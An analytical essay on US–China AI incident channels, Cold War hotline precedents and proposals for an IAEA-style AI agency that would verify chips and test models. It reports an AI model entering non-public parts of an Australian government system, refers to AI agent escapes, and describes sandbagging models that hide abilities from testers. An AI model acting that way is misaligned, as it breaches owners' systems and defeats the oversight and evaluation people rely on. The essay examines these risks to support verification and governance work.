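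Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Even the first could require very little, because an officer who has to approve 120 targets an hour is involved in every decision but has 30 seconds for each.

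Both armed forces also have reasons to automate. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. If speed wins battles, keeping a person in the loop becomes a collaboration problem, and an outside observer can hardly tell whether a person or a program chose a target. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons required less and was easy to keep, because neither country had an obvious reason to let AI launch its missiles.

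Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations", as Frudd reports. This is compatible with his speech in Shenzhen if he objects to rules from an international body but not to arrangements he makes with Xi. But he also said "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has little reason to hold back a model, whatever it has signed. It could still want to warn a rival about an accident, because a warning does not slow its own developers.

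### Who would answer, and what counts as an incident

In November Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments were setting up. Public statements did not say who would staff it, which incidents either side should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had noted that the threshold and form of notification were unclear. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel, and by early December there was no public sign that it had opened. It is also unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the dialogue's November session.

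Outside experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics during a training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the system had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

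Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, about three months after it happened. Governments can't pass on a warning until the company tells them, so Triolo thinks both countries first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The Super Intelligence Force is reportedly considering whether federal law should require laboratories to report security breaches.

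The other government also has to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power grid's control system and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington tells them it was an accident. If they believe Washington would say this after 95% of accidents and 80% of attacks, the message lowers their estimated chance of an attack only from 50% to 46%.

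Washington's account is more convincing if it comes with something an attacker would be reluctant to give away. If Washington would hand over the agent's logs and a way to stop it after 70% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, doing so would lower an estimated 50% chance of an attack to 12.5%. A warning that arrives before China notices anything is also persuasive, since few attackers would reveal their own operation. But logs can also show how a model works, so the company and the US government may hesitate to share them with China.

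A bilateral channel would not have helped Australia. The nuclear notification convention of 1986 obliges a government to warn every country at risk, and an equivalent for AI would need many more members than two. Guterres's request in Bridgetown for shared lessons from serious incidents could lead towards such an agreement, but it would also have to provide for warnings while an accident is happening.

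### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. To save time, the Soviet government announced on public radio that it would withdraw the missiles. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think. Operators at both ends worked around the clock and tested the line every hour.

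The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis almost four years later, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention.

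An AI channel would similarly let one side explain an ambiguous event before the other misreads it. It is hard to know whether the hotline prevented a clash in 1967. Neither leader wanted a clash, and they could also communicate through ambassadors. But the aircraft would probably have reached the *Liberty* before an ambassador's message reached Kosygin.

Leaders decided for themselves when to use the hotline, so it did not need a definition of a crisis. But an agreement of September 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. The United States and China could define an AI incident about as briefly, for instance as any case in which a model enters or disrupts important systems in the other country without permission.

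The United States and Russia added a channel for cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the United States used it to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Russia denied interfering. The message got through, but the channel was designed to clear up misunderstandings and could not settle a dispute over what American officials believed was deliberate interference.

### Incidents at sea

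American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It banned specific acts, such as aiming guns at a ship in a mock attack or shining searchlights at its bridge, and set the signals that captains were to use. Each side passed complaints through its naval attaché, and officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

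Sean Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, credits the agreement with making serious incidents rarer. Relations were improving in 1972, so some of the decrease might have happened anyway. But the navies kept using the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were hostile again. They had good reason to, because a collision could kill sailors on both ships, and the rules required neither side to give up anything it valued much.

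The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, whose movements both navies wanted to keep secret. It also did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships off Crimea because the Soviets disputed the Americans' right to be there, and better signals could not resolve that dispute. An AI agreement may have similar gaps around military systems and models that companies use only internally.

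### Lines that go unanswered

China's record with crisis lines is less encouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's defence minister later refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two sides agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

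Chinese officials have complained that such lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, and Beijing has cut contacts to show its displeasure. It could do the same with the AI channel. The complaint about safety applies less to AI, though, because the best-known escapes by AI agents in 2026 involved American models. China might therefore expect to receive more warnings than it sends, which gives it a reason to keep the line open. Bessent says that Chinese models are behind AI-based attacks, so Washington may also expect to receive more warnings than it sends.

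| Arrangement | What triggers its use | Who runs it | Routine contact | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | The leaders' own judgement | Operators on duty around the clock | Hourly tests | Used in several crises from 1967 |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | A list of banned acts | The two navies | Yearly meetings | Kept working when relations worsened |
| US–China military hotline | Officials' own judgement | The two defence establishments | Irregular | Suspended in 2022, little used since |
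| US–China AI channel (2026) | An undefined "incident" | Not announced | A dialogue attached to the trade talks | No public sign of use |

The US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

The two governments could make the AI channel usable with little effort by naming the offices at each end, staffing them with people who understand AI systems, testing the line daily and holding a yearly review away from the trade talks. They could do this without agreeing on how much to regulate AI. Trump and Xi could announce some of these steps at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne suggests that they will also have to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there.

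## Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA

Inspectors could probably learn to count advanced chips and check large data centres within a few years, if governments let them in. But they could not measure a model's abilities as reliably as the IAEA measures uranium. Nobody has yet offered the United States and China a convincing reason to accept inspection, either. The leaders who revived the idea of an AI agency in September 2026 did not resolve either problem, and the most concrete proposal since then is a voluntary scheme for reporting accidents.

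### From OpenAI's post to the Norwegian–Finnish call

In *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post on OpenAI's blog, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. The agency would have authority only over projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released a model. The three suggested that companies first follow the rules voluntarily and that individual countries then make them compulsory.

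Guterres said three weeks later that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), his advisory body on AI declined to recommend an agency for the time being, but said governments might need one with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre took up the idea again on 21 September 2026. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, Støre said they were responding to worries expressed by people in AI companies, and compared the institution they wanted to the IAEA. The signatories were 22 leaders, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Some reports describe them as 22 states,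 and on 22 September Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This proposal is much weaker than the one from OpenAI's founders, because nothing in it would let the institution stop a release. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for national testers to use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out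 that the call is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, according to the Romanian site DCNews. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the idea, because he considered those groups more focused.

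Nine more countries soon signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Finland and Norway later announced that experts from interested countries would continue the work, but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

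Two of the absent governments have since pursued their own plans. France organised the Paris Call, which Finland also supports. Britain intends to make AI a leading priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed on 12 November to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce international cooperation. They did not list an agency among the areas of cooperation.

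Even the signatories of the Norwegian–Finnish call want different things. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, Türkiye proposed a UN convention at the General Assembly in September, Singapore proposed a framework convention, and Germany proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. All three had supported the call. It is easy to support partly because it leaves the choice between such plans for later.

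### What different bodies would do

"An IAEA for AI" can mean several things, since the IAEA inspects nuclear material, writes safety standards and helps poorer countries use nuclear technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. *International AI Institutions* (Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, 2023) reviews many such proposals and sorts them into seven models.

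| Function | Body in Lewis Ho and colleagues | Model in Maas and Villalobos | An older body that does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus | IPCC |
| Agree on political norms | – | Political consensus and norms | The climate conferences |
| Set standards and align national rules | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO |
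| Check and enforce limits | The same organisation, if members let it monitor them | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards, OPCW |
| Respond to emergencies | – | Stabilisation and emergency response | IAEA accident notification |
| Do research together | AI Safety Project | Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Share the benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

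UN panels, summits and the network of government testers already do some of the work in the first three rows. The comparison with nuclear inspectors matters only for the fourth row, because standards and research don't require access to anyone's buildings.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear safeguards start with a country declaring its nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh. For AI, a country could declare its chips, data centres, training runs and model capabilities.

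| Declared item | What inspectors could check with present methods | What remains hard to check | An obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records, serial numbers, chips on site | Where chips sold in earlier years are now | Buy through front companies |
| Data centres | Location, size, electricity use | What the chips are computing | Describe training as ordinary customer use |
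| Training runs | Developers' records, interviews with staff | Whether the records are complete | Leave a run out |
| Capabilities | Scores on agreed tests, with the developer's help | The most a model can do | Hide an ability, or add it after the test |

Chips are the most promising item. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest patterns. An agency could start counting chips as they leave the factory, although it would also need access to China's growing chip industry. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the equipment that makes the dangerous product.

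A rough calculation gives a sense of the quantities. California's law on advanced AI applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically get about 40% of that. The run therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s, which would draw some 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Newer chips do the same work in smaller numbers.

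Inspectors can find a building that draws 40 megawatts, but they also need a way to learn what happens inside it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that each data-centre chip occasionally record a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would log every training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their snapshots match the log.

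Inspectors can rely on a small sample of chips. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, each chip in the sample has a 2.9% chance of exposing it. Inspectors who check 100 chips have a roughly 95% chance of finding at least one that was used (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰). If the country instead spread the run over 1,000 days using 2,900 chips, the same sample would catch it only about 25% of the time, and inspectors would have to check about 1,030 chips to get back to 95%. This is still far easier than accounting for the plutonium in a large reprocessing plant, where some of the material sticks to the inside of pipes.

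But sampling declared chips at random cannot detect undeclared ones, which was the problem inspectors had in Iraq before 1991. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they could carry out nearly five of these training runs at once.

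Timing a chip's replies to a server could also help to verify its location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be no more than 200 km from the server. A delayed reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone extracts its secret key and lets another device answer for it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software, optional for customers, that estimates a chip's location in a similar way.

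Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to check whether large AI projects comply with rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The paper concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and colleagues (2024), listed simpler methods, including satellite images, customs data, electricity monitoring and visits to chip factories. These could begin with much less research.

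Cost is probably not the main obstacle. If a monitoring device added 1% to the price of a $30,000 chip, equipping a million chips would add $300 million to a $30 billion purchase. That is a little less than the IAEA's regular budget for a year. The 1% is a guess, though, and it leaves out the cost of making the device hard for a government with a good laboratory to tamper with. Old chips without the device would matter less over time. If the computing power of all installed chips doubled every year, those sold before the device was required would supply at most an eighth of the total after three years.

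### Measuring what a model can do

It would be better to limit models' capabilities directly than to limit chips and training runs, which matter because of the models they produce. The leaders who signed the Norwegian–Finnish call want such limits. But capabilities are harder to measure consistently than the mass of uranium-235, because a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. For this reason, the institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States first got three different mathematics scores for the same model.

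A model's capabilities can also change after it is tested. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed methods such as giving a finished model a web browser or training it further on a narrow task. Most improved results on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. An agency that tested a model could therefore have little idea what the same model would be able to do six months later.

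Testing an AI model's abilities is also less reliable than measuring uranium enrichment with a mass spectrometer. Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that developers can train a model to conceal specific abilities unless the user enters a password. An inspector who did not suspect this would record a misleadingly low score. Access to the model's internals and training history would help, but that is the information companies guard most closely.

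On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It said that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before they build anything more powerful. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to set common benchmarks.

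Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and usually falls steadily as developers use more computing power in training, so it could roughly indicate how advanced a model is.

Perplexity needs careful definition, however. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-character passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰. The first divides the passage into 200 tokens, so its perplexity is 2^(400/200), which is 4. The second uses 250 tokens, so its perplexity is 2^(400/250), or about 3. The second looks better only because it cuts the text into smaller pieces. Testers can solve this by measuring per character, and they can keep the text secret so that nobody trains on it.

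A harder problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is. Developers now give models much of their skill at programming and hacking in a later stage of training, by rewarding successful actions. A model may become far more capable during this stage while its predictions of ordinary text stay the same or get worse. Perplexity might therefore work as one warning sign among several, but a poorly chosen limit could let the most dangerous models through.

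### Copies and cheaper training

Even a perfect count of chips would be less useful once a developer had finished training a model. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter fills one byte. It fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it could if someone took 8 kg of plutonium. Similarly, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

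Control over hardware still gives some protection after a model is stolen, because running a large model for millions of users, or running thousands of agents at once, requires many chips. It does little against someone who needs to run only a few copies. If developers publish a model for anyone to download, an agency could act only before publication.

Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less computation over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 450 in four. The 450 chips would draw around 0.6 megawatts, which is hard to spot on a satellite image or an electricity bill.

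An agency could lower its limit on computing power every year, but it would then have to inspect universities and ordinary companies as well as a few giant data centres. Eventually the limit would cover so much harmless work that governments would stop enforcing it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) offers a partial answer. Better methods also help the developers with the most chips, who will usually discover a new capability first. Inspecting the largest projects would then give everyone else some years to prepare before smaller groups could do the same. Hardware controls would therefore gain time, and their value depends on whether governments use that time to strengthen their defences.

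### What would bring in the United States and China

States accepted IAEA inspectors partly because they got reactors and fuel in return. A similar offer might appeal to many signatories of the Norwegian–Finnish call, who asked that all regions get access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya or Moldova could gain a good deal from cheap computing power. But the United States and China already have chips and models, so an agency has nothing of this kind to offer them.

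An AI agency also cannot exempt the United States and China from inspection in the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agency that inspected only other countries would miss most of the models that worry people.

An earlier plan for atomic energy is a closer precedent for an AI agency than the IAEA. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed a UN authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, because it did not want to lose its advantage before it could inspect its rival. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept inspectors while it was behind, so the plan failed. The IAEA was created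 11 years later, and it was possible partly because it did not restrict the superpowers' arsenals.

The United States and China would therefore need a bargain that covers each other's AI development. Stubb told Politico that guardrails were in both countries' interest, according to DCNews. That is plausible for guardrails against accidents and against AI helping terrorists, which would hurt both countries. Under a limit on training, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a pause only under similar conditions.

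The United States restricts what Nvidia can sell to China, and as part of an agreement it could relax those limits for chips that report their location or use. China's reaction to the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, suggests this would be difficult. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the chip and mentioned American calls for tracking features. China would probably accept a monitoring device only if its own engineers could examine the design and the same device were installed in American data centres. The United States would then have to let Chinese engineers study the security of its best machines, or find a third party that both countries trust.

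Private ownership complicates the bargain. State utilities often owned nuclear plants in 1970, whereas an American government that agreed to AI inspections would be opening up companies with shareholders and trade secrets. The OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a better precedent. Congress had to pass a law in 1998 that provided for search warrants when a chemical company refuses to admit the inspectors. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world should govern AI as it has governed earlier global risks. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW for eight years. But chemical companies did not expect one competitor to win the whole industry, as AI developers may.

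Companies can also make an agreement easier to reach. OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. It cites the ground it lost to competitors as an argument for common standards, according to Anews. Regroup Playbook reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A developer that wants to slow down without falling behind is an unusual ally for an inspectorate, but it will remain one only while it believes that its rivals would face the same inspections.

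### What the critics say

Regroup Playbook objects to comparing AI with nuclear technology. It argues that governments restricted nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life. An agency that adapts its rules as the technology spreads, as ICAO does, might therefore suit AI better. This is right about most uses of AI. A bank's chatbot, for example, doesn't need an inspector. The objection is less convincing for the training of the largest models, which a small number of companies do in a small number of places. The nuclear comparison fits that stage fairly well, as long as training requires so much hardware.

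Delay is a more serious objection. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, but inspection did not become general until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch says that a global agreement would take years, while companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing law, including the law against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

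Spielkamp's remedy is faster and does not rule out an agency later, but it is incomplete because an American court cannot assure Beijing that American developers have stopped a training run, and no European regulator can inspect a Chinese laboratory. Some verification can begin before governments agree on limits. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has not taken effect, because several countries, including the United States and China, never ratified it. Its preparatory commission built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests. Governments could pay now for research on chip monitoring and test it in a few data centres whose operators agree. Nuclear tests were easier to monitor, however, because a seismic station can detect them without anyone entering a secret laboratory.

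Companies might also capture the agency. They have the best engineers and the money, and OpenAI is already proposing a measure that an authority might use to judge it. Governments can reduce the financial part of this risk by funding the agency through a levy on AI chips. If the world spent $400 billion a year on these chips, a levy of 0.1% would raise $400 million, roughly what the IAEA gets from its members, and no company could withhold its share after a bad report. The shortage of expertise is harder to fix, because good inspectors would mostly come from the industry and many would hope to return to it.

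Critics can cite Iran as evidence that inspection doesn't prevent a crisis. The usual reply is that the inspectors did find the violations and the major powers failed to respond well. I don't think this reply is enough for AI, because harm could follow detection much sooner. Iran still had to enrich its uranium further and build a weapon, whereas a developer can use or copy a forbidden model the day it is finished. An inspectorate would have to detect a violation during training, which leaves about 100 days in the earlier example. By comparison, the IAEA's Board took 15 months to refer its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council.

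### A narrower body

Several people in the industry want shared standards rather than an inspectorate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a "global standards body" in the summer of 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on shared standards for frontier models, according to Regroup Playbook. Companies that audit AI also want a benchmark that customers everywhere recognise, and businesses complain that differing national standards raise their costs. Agreeing on a standard is mostly a coordination problem, so a standards body could work without the right to enter facilities.

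A body that only tested models would be somewhat harder to set up. It would need secure computers, skilled staff and permission from developers. Some developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The body could help countries that have no testers of their own, but, as with the national institutes, a company could stop cooperating after an unwelcome result.

The power to convene states when a model crosses a threshold has attracted less attention, but it may be the most practical part of the Norwegian–Finnish call. A capability measure that only triggers an urgent meeting can be much less reliable than one used to ban a product, because a false alarm wastes only a few days of officials' time. Governments would still have to choose the thresholds and decide who announces that a model has crossed one, and a developer might not disclose a model it uses only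 internally.

The smallest proposal came from Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, who told the October meeting that interested countries could run a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. Participants would first agree on categories and which details to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. Developers, governments, businesses and other users would contribute. Finland and Norway did not say whether anyone had accepted the plan.

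Wong cited aviation, where one American scheme suggests what would make people report mistakes. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. A hospital whose AI agent deleted patient records would likewise have little reason to tell anyone without similar protection.

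The pilot doesn't depend on the United States or China, because the countries that buy AI systems can collect reports from their own users. If 30 countries recorded failures in the same way, they might notice that what looked like an isolated accident in each country was a fault in a popular model. The reports would not cover models that companies have not released, including some that an inspectorate would most need to see.
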